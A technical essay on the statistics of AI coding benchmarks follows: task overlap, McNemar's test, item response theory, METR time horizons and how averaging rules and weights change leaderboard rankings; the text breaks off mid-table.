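The top two entries on Verified each solve 396 of the 500 tasks.

| | Second entry solves | Second entry fails |
|---|---|---|
| First entry solves | 378 | 18 |
| First entry fails | 18 | 86 |

They have the same result on 464 tasks. The other 36 are discordant, meaning that one entry solves the task and the other doesn't.

For a larger group of systems, Liu and colleagues define the effective number of tasks as the number that at least one system solves and at least one fails. All other tasks add the same amount to every system's score.

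| Group | Solved by all | Solved by none | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 378 | 86 | 36 |
| Top 5 | 334 | 60 | 106 |
| Top 10 | 285 | 51 | 164 |
| Top 20 | 250 | 41 | 209 |
| Top 50 | 146 | 35 | 319 |

For all 134 Verified submissions, the effective number is 468. It falls towards the top of the ranking partly because removing systems from a group can never raise it. Comparing groups of the same size on different benchmarks is fairer. The top ten on Lite, where scores are much lower, differ on 161 of 299 tasks (54%), while the top ten on Verified differ on 33%.

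Difficulty explains a good part of this pattern. The Verified reviewers estimated that 49% of the 285 tasks that all ten leaders solve would take a person under 15 minutes, and that none would take over four hours. Of the 51 tasks that no leader solves, they estimated that 14% would take under 15 minutes and 33% over an hour. Some of the 51 may be broken, and the about seven tasks rated under 15 minutes are the first ones to check.

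### Do the leaders have different strengths?

Systems with similar scores could still be good at different things. To check this, Liu and colleagues measured nesting, the share of the weaker system's successes that the stronger system also achieves:

nesting = tasks that both solve / tasks that the weaker system solves

A nesting of 1 means that the weaker system solves nothing that the stronger one fails. For the top two entries, nesting is 378/396, or 0.955. If the stronger system's successes fell on tasks at random, the expected nesting would be its overall success rate, 396/500, or 0.792. Among the 16 systems that solve at least 370 tasks, the median nesting is 0.935, compared with an expected value of 0.774.

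Any two systems will tend to solve the same easy tasks, so almost any pair should overlap more than a random baseline. Such overlap is therefore weak evidence for Liu and colleagues' conclusion that coding agents have converged. The baseline is also higher for better systems, which leaves them less room to exceed it, so the last column of this table gives the observed excess as a share of the largest possible excess.

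| Tasks solved | Systems | Median nesting | Expected | Share of possible excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370 or more | 16 | 0.935 | 0.774 | 71% |
| 300–369 | 38 | 0.913 | 0.708 | 70% |
| 200–299 | 48 | 0.828 | 0.530 | 63% |
| 100–199 | 23 | 0.712 | 0.370 | 54% |

By this measure, better systems overlap more, but the leaders overlap barely more than the group just below them, so "converged" seems a bit strong.

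The top two entries together solve 414 tasks, and the top ten together solve 449. Going from 396 to 449 would be a decent gain, but it would require picking a correct patch out of ten for each task.

### McNemar's test

Suppose the leader solves b tasks that its rival fails, and the rival solves c tasks that the leader fails. If the two systems were equally good, each of these tasks would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test calculates how often b + c fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as b to c. If the answer is less than 5%, researchers usually treat the lead as more than luck. Tasks that both systems solve or both fail don't affect the result.

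Between adjacent systems in the Verified top thirty, the median number of discordant tasks, which one system solves and the other doesn't, is 61, and the median lead is one task. A pair with both median values would split those tasks 31 to 30, the most even split possible for 61 coin tosses. To pass the test, the leading system would need a split of 39 to 22, a lead of 17 tasks or 3.4 points.

Testing both systems on the same tasks reduces the standard error of the lead. For a small lead, the standard error is about √(b + c)/n, where b + c is the number of tasks that only one of the two systems solved and n is the total number of tasks. With 61 such tasks out of 500, it is 1.6 points. If each system had faced its own random set of 500 tasks, the error at a score of 75% would be 2.7 points.

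Liu and colleagues ran the test on neighbouring pairs in four versions of SWE-bench:

| Version | Tasks | Systems compared | Gap from first to last | Neighbouring pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 500 | 30 | 8.8 points | 0 of 29 |
| Lite | 299 | 30 | 21.1 points | 0 of 29 |
| Multimodal | 301 | 12 | 18.3 points | 0 of 11 |
| Full test set | 2,294 | 24 | 52.4 points | 14 of 23 |

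The Verified result is less bad than it sounds, because the top thirty systems lie within 44 tasks of each other. Neighbours in the ranking are one and a half tasks apart on average, which is too small a gap for any statistical test to separate them. On the full test set, the median gap between neighbours is 42 tasks.

Systems further apart on Verified are easier to separate. The test separates 194 of the 435 pairs in the top thirty. With Holm's correction, it separates 41. The correction sets a stricter standard because some of several hundred tests will find a difference by luck.

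Each submission has only one run, so some discordant tasks reflect chance variation between runs rather than a difference between systems. If a system's score varies between runs by 0.7 points, the smallest spread that Bjarnason and colleagues found, two of its runs would disagree on about 25 of the 500 tasks. At their median spread of 1.5 points, the runs would disagree on about 110.

The test can still confirm large gains. The best system on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 failed about 95 tasks, and Claude Fable 5 later failed only about 25. Even if the two systems had no failures in common, Claude Fable 5 would win about 95 of the 120 tasks on which they differed, far more than chance would explain.

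### Tiers instead of ranks

Liu and colleagues propose publishing tiers. They go down the ranking and add each system to the current tier until McNemar's test separates one from the tier's top system. That system then starts a new tier. On Verified this gives three:

- 8 systems that solve 382 to 396 tasks
- 12 systems that solve 362 to 378 tasks
- 10 systems that solve 352 to 359 tasks

With Holm's correction there are only two tiers, of 19 and 11 systems. The boundaries are also somewhat arbitrary, because the last system in the first tier and the first in the second are only four tasks apart, and the test can't separate them. Two systems in the same tier aren't necessarily equally good, since a larger benchmark might separate them.

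### How many tasks would reverse the order?

If the leader solves b tasks that its rival fails, and the rival solves c tasks that the leader fails, the leader is ahead by b − c tasks. Removing a task that only the leader solves cuts this lead by one. Removing b − c of these tasks produces a tie, and removing one more puts the rival ahead. The rival can be put ahead this way whenever c is at least 1.

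If one model solves 31 tasks that a second model fails, and the second solves 30 that the first fails, removing two of the 31 reverses their ranking. A split of 39 to 22 is statistically significant under McNemar's test, but removing 18 of the 39, or 3.6% of Verified, would still reverse it. OpenAI's reviewers judged 82 of the 500 tasks faulty, so even a statistically significant lead can depend on which tasks the benchmark's makers kept.

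This is a worst case, because the tasks are chosen after seeing the results. Removing tasks for an unrelated reason would usually remove some successes from both systems.

When a benchmark runs each task several times, a single task can change the gap between two models by more than one success. On Toolathlon, GPT-5 succeeded in 99 of 324 runs and Claude 4 Sonnet in 97. If GPT-5 solved some task in all three runs and Claude solved it in none, removing that task would put Claude ahead by 97 to 96.

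### Deleting old tasks and adding new ones

Deleting the tasks that every leader solves may not make a benchmark better at separating neighbouring ranks. Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty on only the 209 tasks that separate members of the top twenty. The gap between first and thirtieth place grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but McNemar's test still found no significant difference within any of the 29 neighbouring pairs.

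A one-task lead is worth 0.2 percentage points on 500 tasks and about 0.5 on 209. The evidence for the lead is the same in both cases, because deleting the other tasks doesn't change b or c, the numbers of tasks that only one of the two systems solves, for any pair in the top twenty. Three neighbouring pairs swapped places, but each swap must involve a system outside the top twenty, since the deleted tasks count equally for every system inside it. Deleting tasks makes a benchmark cheaper to run, but it doesn't make small leads more reliable.

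Adding more tasks of the same kind does help, but very slowly. If new tasks split in the same proportions as the old ones, the benchmark has to grow by a factor of

k = 1.96² × (b + c) / (b − c)²

before the observed lead passes the test. Liu and colleagues applied this to the ten leading pairs of neighbours on Verified, leaving out two tied pairs. The median factor was 52, which means about 26,000 tasks.

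Far fewer tasks would be needed to separate two systems if the tasks favoured one of them more consistently. If 54 of every 500 tasks are discordant and they split 60 to 40, about 900 tasks are enough. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest judging new tasks by how much they add to such an imbalance. This is risky if taken literally, because keeping a task on the grounds that a current leader fails it influences which system wins. It would be safer to choose a new kind of task in advance, such as larger changes or less common languages, and keep every sound task whichever system it favours.

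### Item response theory

A plain average treats every task alike. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of the tasks and the ability of the systems together:

1. Give each system an ability θ. Give each task a difficulty d and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.
2. Assume that the chance P of a system solving a task is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d))). It is 50% when ability equals difficulty.
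3. Have a computer find the values that best fit the recorded passes and failures.
4. Calculate how much each task tells us about a system of a given ability, which is a² × P × (1 − P). This quantity is called information. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all tasks.

If a task has a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty half a unit below a system's ability, the system has a 73% chance of solving it, and the information is 0.79. If the difficulty is two units below, the chance is 98% and the information is only 0.07. About eleven of the easier tasks would therefore give as much information as one of the harder ones.

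On Verified, Liu and colleagues found a total information of 278 for the median system and 118 for systems at the level of the top ten, so the standard error is about 50% larger for the leaders (0.092 against 0.060). The estimated abilities correlated at 0.971 with the ordinary scores, so the method changes the overall order very little.

They also found that the tasks on which all of the top ten systems got the same result have a higher average discrimination (2.52) than the 164 tasks on which their results differ (1.82). Many of the tasks in the first group separate the systems of 2025 from those of 2023 very well but can't separate the 2025 leaders from each other. A benchmark maker who kept only the most discriminating tasks would therefore keep many that are useless for comparing the leaders. The model also assumes a single kind of ability, so it can't represent a system that is good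 at Django and bad at SymPy.

### Rank intervals and resolution

*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) gives each system a range of possible ranks, based on paired tests between every two systems with Holm's correction. If 2 of 30 systems are significantly better than system X and 15 are significantly worse, X's rank is from 3 to 15.

A common shortcut is to resample the data many times and record how the ranks change. In simulations with tied systems, the resulting ranges contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for ranges from paired tests. Systems at the top of a leaderboard are often close or tied, which is a good reason to avoid the shortcut.

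Neuhof and Benjamini also predict a system's rank on new data. One example is TabArena, which compares 44 machine-learning models on 51 datasets. They calculate a range of ranks for each dataset, then sort the lower and upper ends separately. The predicted range runs from the 13th lowest of the lower ends to the 39th lowest of the upper ends. At these settings, the method guarantees only a 45% chance that the range will contain the new rank, so a narrow range can give a false sense of certainty.

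The ranges can also differ a lot between subjects. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, the 15 models form several distinct groups in high-school macroeconomics but cannot be separated in abstract algebra. Such ranges would be useful for each project in SWE-bench, but Verified has only one Flask task and two seaborn tasks, which is far too few.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) uses a stricter standard than a single significant result. It divides the number of tasks in a benchmark by the number needed to detect a true lead of the observed size 80% of the time, and treats the lead as unresolved if the ratio is below 1. A resolved lead must therefore be at least 2.8 standard errors. A lead that only just passes the usual 5% test has a ratio of about 0.49.

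Of 40 comparisons between small open models on four older tests, 11 were unresolved. These included every lead of two points or less and no lead of more than five. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions, 4 of the 9 pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten were unresolved.

That number rose to 6 when Kotawala accounted for questions on the same subject being related. The fourth-placed model led the fifth by 6.6 points, and 432 independent questions would have been enough to confirm a lead of that size. But the lead came largely from particular subjects, so confirming it would take 13,621 questions. Liu and colleagues' tests don't make this adjustment, although 46% of Verified comes from Django, so even some of the differences they detected between pairs may be less certain than they appear.

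### DeltaSelect: a small set of tasks for one purpose

Full benchmarks are too expensive to run after every small change to an agent. Conn (2026), in *DeltaSelect*, looked for a handful of tasks that could show whether a change had helped. The tasks come from DeepSWE, the 113-task benchmark that Datacurve hosts (not the model DeepSWE-preview). Its published results cover 50 combinations of model and effort setting, usually with four runs per task. Conn's method ranks the tasks like this:

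1. For each combination, pick one of its runs on the task at random and note the share of the required new tests that it passed.
2. Calculate the correlation between these shares and the combinations' scores on the whole benchmark.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the fifth percentile, the value that 95% of the correlations exceed.

Only 22 tasks reached 0.50, and the median was 0.32. When results were counted as passes or failures instead of shares, only 11 tasks reached 0.50. One run of one task is usually weak evidence about a system's overall score.

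The method then takes tasks from the top of the ranking until the budget runs out. In one example, Conn calculated that running nine tasks once each would separate Claude Opus 5 from Gemini 3.6 Flash for $113, while the published runs cost $3,064. But this is a projection from old runs, and Conn chose the pair because the full benchmark already separated them by 20 points. Some of the saving also comes from using partial credit and running each task only once.

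Conn also used eight tasks to guide revisions to an agent's instructions. The score rose from 36.5% to 42.4%, but with so few tasks, a gain of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.33). The cost fell by 58% and was lower on all eight tasks, which is much stronger evidence of a real improvement (p = 0.008).

Tasks that track scores across 50 combinations that vary widely in strength may still separate two leaders poorly, for the same reason as the highly discriminating tasks on Verified. Conn recommends DeltaSelect for comparing two versions of one agent, not for ranking models. Developers have to measure a new baseline in their own harness because the published scores didn't carry over.

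### METR's time horizons

The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, expresses results in hours of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person needs, not how long the model runs. The calculation resembles item response theory, with human time in place of difficulty. METR runs a model six times on each task and fits the curve

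chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A model with a two-hour horizon may always solve some two-hour tasks and always fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

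A strong model solves nearly all the short tasks, so its time horizon depends mainly on the long ones, and METR's set has never had many of those. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks in the original set were one to four hours long, the range that covered the leading models' progress in 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimated horizon. But METR had measured how long humans took on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for most of the others.

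The larger set was soon too easy to measure the next model precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the set has few very long tasks and is close to saturation, which makes the interval much wider. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

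*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including uncertainty about human completion times widens the intervals by 14%. If all the times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more certain than any single horizon.

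However, equal steps on the time scale may not be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks with 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

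METR updated its measurements again in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Longer tasks should make it easier to put an upper limit on the best models' horizons, as long as the estimates of how long people take are about right.

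## The arithmetic of averaging over domains and benchmarks

A pass rate on one benchmark gives every task the same weight. Anyone who averages over domains, or combines several benchmarks into one figure as the published indices do, must also choose how much weight to give each domain or benchmark. Equal weighting is one such choice, and the choice can change which system ranks first.

### Toolathlon with two sets of weights

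Li and colleagues sort Toolathlon's 108 tasks into seven domains and give a score for each. A pooled average counts every task equally, so larger domains have more influence. An equal-weight average is the mean of the seven domain scores. The table shows the 2025 results for GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, which attempted every task three times. The task and success counts are calculated from the rounded percentages.

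| Domain | Tasks | GPT-5 | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-5's lead in successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 15 | 20.0% | 33.3% | −6 |
| Campus | 18 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |
| Finance | 10 | 13.3% | 30.0% | −5 |
| Tech | 19 | 40.4% | 26.3% | +8 |
| Business | 18 | 38.9% | 25.9% | +7 |
| Daily | 17 | 39.2% | 33.3% | +3 |
| E-commerce | 11 | 12.1% | 27.3% | −5 |
| **Pooled average** | 108 | 30.6% | 29.9% | +2 |
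| **Equal-weight average** | | 28.2% | 29.9% | |

The seven domain scores add up to 197.2 for GPT-5 and 209.4 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Dividing each sum by seven gives the equal-weight averages in the last row.

GPT-5 does better in tech, business and daily tasks, which make up half of the benchmark, while Claude does better in research, finance and e-commerce, which make up a third. If all domains are weighted equally, each group of three gets three-sevenths of the average, so GPT-5 loses its lead. Claude's score barely changes because its domain scores are close to each other.

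Neither lead means much, since each score has a standard error of nearly 4 points. The domain scores are even less certain, with standard errors of roughly 9 to 12 points, because each domain has only 10 to 19 tasks. If GPT-5 were equally good in all seven domains, its best and worst scores would typically be about 27 points apart. They are 28 points apart, from 12.1% in e-commerce to 40.4% in tech, which is weak evidence that GPT-5 is better in some domains than in others.

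Pooling makes sense if the mix of tasks resembles the work that the reader cares about. If the sizes of the domains only reflect how many tasks the makers happened to write, it makes sense to weight the domains equally. But equal weights depend on where the makers drew the boundaries, so tech would count twice if they had split it into two domains. For a company that runs online shops, the e-commerce column is more useful than either average, though it comes from only 11 tasks.

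The choice of weights matters less for the rest of the list. Among the 17 models and settings that Li and colleagues tested, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet are the only two that swap places. (Two other pairs, tied in the pooled average, separate slightly.)

### Four benchmarks in one average

The differences in size are much larger between benchmarks than between Toolathlon's domains. Suppose someone wants a single coding score from SWE-bench Verified, Toolathlon, DS-1000 and SciCode, counting whole problems in SciCode. These are the weights, along with invented scores for one system:

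| Benchmark | Tasks | Share of pooled average | Points per task with equal weights | Invented score | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 500 | 30% | 0.050 | 90% | 1.3 |
| Toolathlon | 108 | 6% | 0.231 | 75% | 4.2 |
| DS-1000 | 1,000 | 60% | 0.025 | 80% | 1.3 |
| SciCode | 65 | 4% | 0.385 | 10% | 3.7 |

The pooled average is 80%, and the equal-weight average is 64%. The pooled average mostly reflects performance on DS-1000. In the equal-weight average, one SciCode problem counts as much as 15 DS-1000 problems, even though Hu and colleagues found faults in nearly all of SciCode's original problems that cause correct work to be rejected.

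*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives the error of an equal-weight average. If the benchmarks are independent of each other, their variances add up. For k benchmarks, where benchmark i has nᵢ tasks and a score of pᵢ,

standard error = (1/k) × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + … + pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ )

With the invented scores, this is

¼ × √( 0.00018 + 0.00174 + 0.00016 + 0.00138 ) = 0.015

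or about 1.5 points. Toolathlon supplies 50% of the variance and SciCode 40%. Doubling DS-1000 to 2,000 problems would hardly change the error, while 108 more Toolathlon tasks would reduce it to 1.3 points. The pooled average has a smaller error, 0.9 points, but only because it consists mainly of the largest benchmark.

*HAKARI-Bench* (2026), which compares models that search document collections, estimated this kind of error by resampling instead of using a formula. It uses small sets of 50 to 200 queries. Resampling within each benchmark 2,000 times gave the equal-weight averages of 33 models a 95% interval of about ±2.1 points. Models about a point or more apart still almost never swapped places, presumably because they all faced the same queries, but models about 0.1 points apart swapped in 31% to 45% of the resamples. *HAKARI-Bench* therefore advises against reading a gap of less than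 one point as a difference in rank.

The 1.5-point error also covers only the choice of tasks within these four benchmarks, and another evaluator might have chosen four others. The invented scores have a standard deviation of 36 points, so if the four benchmarks were a random draw from all possible coding benchmarks, the error of their average would be about 18 points. Benchmarks aren't chosen at random, so the 18 points shouldn't be taken literally. But the 1.5-point error applies only to claims about these four benchmarks, not to broader claims about coding ability.

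### Equal weights and unequal influence

If system X leads system Y by 2 points on each of SWE-bench Verified, DS-1000 and SciCode but trails it by 8 points on Toolathlon, Y leads the equally weighted average by half a point, even though X is ahead on three of the four benchmarks. Benchmarks where systems' scores differ widely affect the ranking more than those where scores are close.

Statisticians who study league tables have long known that a component's weight can differ from its importance to the total. *Weights and importance in linear aggregation* (Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo) measures a component's importance by how much the variance of the total would shrink if that component were the same for everyone. In a 2008 university ranking, the ratio of staff to students had a declared weight of 20% but only 9% of the measured importance, while employers' opinions had a declared weight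 of 10% and 24% of the importance. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, 2013) reports similar mismatches in several indices, and says that correlations between components often make it impossible to get the intended importance by adjusting the weights.

Correlation between benchmarks also affects coding averages. An average that includes both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro gives double weight to repairing code repositories, whatever weights its makers declare.

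Saturation makes the mismatch worse over time. When all leading systems score about 95% on Verified, the benchmark still has a 25% weight but adds nearly the same amount to each system's average, so the other three benchmarks determine the ranking. Chance also spreads scores further apart on small benchmarks. SciCode's error of 3.7 points would produce gaps between equally good systems almost three times as wide as those on DS-1000.

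One remedy is to standardise the scores by subtracting the systems' average score on each benchmark and dividing by their standard deviation, so that every benchmark has the same spread. But if the leaders on Verified have a standard deviation of half a point, a single task, worth 0.2 points, becomes a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, so standardising mostly amplifies luck. The result also depends on which systems are in the table.

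Averages also let a high score on one benchmark make up for a low score on another. With equal weights, a system can lose 30 points on one benchmark and recover them with 10 extra points on each of the other three. This is fine if the jobs are interchangeable or if a user can send each one to the system that handles it best, but it is misleading if the user needs one system to do them all. An agent that repairs code very well but fails most data analysis tasks can have the same average as one that is decent at both.

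### Alternatives to the plain mean

The following invented example has three new systems, A, B and C, and two old ones, P and Q, that could serve as a baseline. All scores are percentages.

| Domain | A | B | C | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| 2 | 90 | 60 | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 55 | 5 | 50 |

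A is excellent in two domains and nearly useless in one. B is steady. C wins three domains narrowly and loses two. Each of them comes first under some rule:

| Rule | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 60.0 | 58.0 | 56.0 | A |
| Geometric mean | 47.6 | 57.9 | 55.4 | B |
| Mean of scores divided by P's | 1.56 | 2.96 | 3.10 | C |
| Mean of scores divided by Q's | 4.44 | 3.32 | 2.92 | A |
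| Mean rank (lower is better) | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | C |
| Trimmed mean, without the best and worst domain | 66.7 | 60.0 | 56.7 | A |
| Worst domain | 10 | 50 | 45 | B |

**Scaling to a baseline** can reverse the whole ranking. Dividing by P's scores makes domain 5 dominate the average, because P scored only 5% there and C's 55% is an elevenfold improvement. Dividing by Q's scores makes domain 1 dominate, and A is strongest there. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, warned against the common practice of dividing each computer's results by those of a reference machine and taking the arithmetic mean. They recommended the geometric mean instead.

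**The geometric mean** multiplies the k scores and takes the kth root. Dividing by a baseline then changes every system's result by the same factor, so the systems rank in the same order with baseline P, baseline Q or no baseline.

Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong", because it doesn't track the time a computer takes to do its work. In an example taken from Fleming and Wallace, processor Y needs 10 units of time for one program, weighted 60%, and 80 for another, weighted 40%. Y is the slowest of three processors by weighted arithmetic mean, at 38, but the fastest by weighted geometric mean, at 23.0. Smith advised adding up the times first and only then dividing by a reference.

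Smith's argument applies fairly well to pass rates. If the goal is to complete as many tasks as possible, the relevant number is the expected count of successes, an arithmetic mean weighted by how often each kind of task comes up. The geometric mean is suited to jobs that require one task from each domain. If the chances of success are independent, the probability of completing the whole job is the product of the system's scores, which is 2.5% for A, 6.5% for B and 5.2% for C. The geometric mean ranks the systems in the same order.

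The geometric mean also has an awkward property: a single zero makes the whole result zero. Eight entries on Princeton's SciCode leaderboard solved no problems, so they would get a combined score of zero however well they did elsewhere. The harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of 1/score, punishes weak domains even more. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) uses an adjusted version for its headline score, because a few good results can make an ordinary average look too optimistic. For scores of 90, 90 and 30, the arithmetic mean is 70 and the harmonic mean is 54. (*ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for models that read long texts, uses this example but prints 50.6, apparently by mistake.)

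**The trimmed mean** was developed for a different problem, comparing programs that learn to play Atari video games (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*). Researchers usually scale each game so that random play scores 0 and an average person scores 1. Two programs scored above 50 on James Bond, which pulled up their averages over 55 games. The median avoids this, but it would stay the same even if a program scored zero on nearly half the games. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, a trimmed mean that drops the lowest and highest quarters of all runs and averages the rest. It needs far fewer runs than the median to detect a given improvement.

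Pass rates can't exceed 100%, so they don't produce such extreme outliers unless someone divides them by a small baseline. Without such outliers, trimming mainly hides failures. In the invented table, it raises A's score from 60.0 to 66.7 because it discards the domain in which A is nearly useless. Evaluators should also never trim individual passes and failures. If a system passes 75% of its tasks, trimming the lowest quarter of its results removes every failure and raises the mean to 100%.

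**The mean rank** ignores the size of each lead. C wins because it is slightly better in three domains, though it is 40 and 45 points behind A in the other two. Some leaderboards use the win rate instead, the share of comparisons with other systems that a system wins. *fev-bench* (2025) includes a short proof that this always gives the same order. With M systems,

win rate = 1 − (mean rank − 1) / (M − 1)

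so C's mean rank of 1.8 is a win rate of 60%. Ranks do make it harder to game a benchmark by training on a few of its tasks. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated that a typical model would need training on 22 of the 24 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard to reach first place by win rate, compared with 13 by arithmetic mean.

Scoring by **the worst domain** is the most cautious rule, and it suits someone who can't tolerate failure in any domain. But it ignores the other six scores. The lowest of seven uncertain scores is also probably low partly by chance, so GPT-5's 12.1% in e-commerce probably understates how well it does in its weakest domain.

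### Arrow's theorem and the cost of variety

Another weakness of mean ranks is that adding a system can change the order of the others, even when their scores stay the same. Suppose a fourth system, D, joins A, B and C with scores of 55, 55, 40, 40 and 5. D is worse than both A and B in every domain, so their ranks don't change. But it beats C in domains 1 and 2, where C drops from third to fourth. C's mean rank goes from 1.8 to 2.2, and B takes first place with 2.0.

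This also happens with real models. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 15 models on high-school world history by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and length of output. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude 3 Opus. The paper found such reversals in 44 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

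Deciding each pair of models by majority vote fixes this problem but can produce cycles. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, so no ranking can agree with all three results. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about elections in 1950 explains why fixing one problem leads to another. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply it to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. A benchmark that combines only rankings should ideally meet four conditions:

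1. No single task dictates the overall order.
2. If every task ranks model X above model Y, so does the benchmark.
3. The order of X and Y depends only on how the tasks rank those two, not on other models.
4. The method works for any combination of rankings, with at least three tasks and three models.

Arrow's theorem says that no method can meet all four conditions. Mean rank fails the third. Majority voting fails the fourth, because some combinations of rankings produce a cycle instead of an order.

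The theorem doesn't apply to averages of raw scores, because they use the size of each lead, so adding system D doesn't affect the other systems' averages. But these averages depend on each task's scale. Zhang and Hardt show this by replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which brings all models' scores on that task closer together without changing their expected order on it. The overall order can still change, because that task now has less influence on the average relative to the others.

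They looked for the mixture of noise that would reverse the most pairs of models and compared the result with how much the tasks disagree. On their scale of disagreement, 0 means all tasks rank the models identically and 1 means the rankings look random.

| Benchmark | Disagreement between tasks | Share of model pairs that noise can reverse |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% |
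| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% |

The two quantities had a correlation of 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores. The correlation was 0.61 for benchmarks that combine rankings, which were disturbed by adding weaker models instead of noise. The 0.96 may be inflated, because Zhang and Hardt included two artificial benchmarks at the extremes, one with identical tasks and one with random scores. The reversals are a worst case, because the noise can replace up to about 99% of a task's answers. When at least half of the answers have to stay correct, the share for OpenLLM falls from 54% to 13%.

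Combining benchmarks adds information about how systems rank only to the extent that the benchmarks disagree, and when they disagree, the ranking depends on the weights. If Verified, Toolathlon, DS-1000 and SciCode all ranked systems in the same order, any sensible average would give that order, but so would any one of the four alone.

Arrow's theorem requires a method that can handle every possible combination of rankings, and real benchmarks don't produce all of them. Gordienko and colleagues looked for cases in which all the models can be placed along a line so that each measure's ranking peaks at one point and falls with distance from it in either direction. Majority voting then gives a consistent order. This condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tried, or 41%.

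In many published tables, the choice of averaging rule also makes little difference. *ATLAS* ranked 26 models by arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means. The three rankings had correlations of at least 0.995, and no model moved by more than three places. In *FinTrace* (2026), which tests how 13 models use financial tools, giving automatic checks and AI judges equal weight produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.974 with the published one. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) combined energy use over seven sets of tasks by a plain sum and by a geometric mean. In the sum, the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench accounted for 27% to 36% of the variation between systems, about twice an equal share. The geometric mean reduced this imbalance, but the two rankings still had a correlation of at least 0.985.

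These correlations are good evidence for the broad order of the models but much weaker evidence for which one is first. Toolathlon's two averages also have a correlation above 0.99 across its 17 entries, yet a different model comes second under each. The easiest way to check a lead is to calculate how much the weights would have to change to reverse it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, first under both averages, beats GPT-5 in six of the seven domains and trails by 3.9 points in daily tasks. If the other six domains shared the remaining weight equally, daily tasks would have to make up about three-quarters of the average for GPT-5 to draw level. GPT-5's lead over Claude 4 Sonnet, however, disappears when the weight of daily tasks falls from 16% to 14% and the other weights change by similarly small amounts.

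## Combined indices in use and how they change

Two organisations publish combined indices that cover coding. Artificial Analysis averages a few current benchmarks, and Epoch AI fits a statistical model to dozens of old and new ones. Both often change which benchmarks they include, so a score is hard to interpret without its version or date.

### One average from three benchmarks

The Coding Agent Index from Artificial Analysis scores agents, each of which is a model in a particular harness with particular settings. Version 2.1, from November 2026, weights three benchmarks equally, and each agent attempts every task three times.

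| Benchmark | Tasks | Kind of work | Index points per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 132 | Changing the code of real open-source projects | 0.25 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 66 | Technical jobs on a command line | 0.51 |
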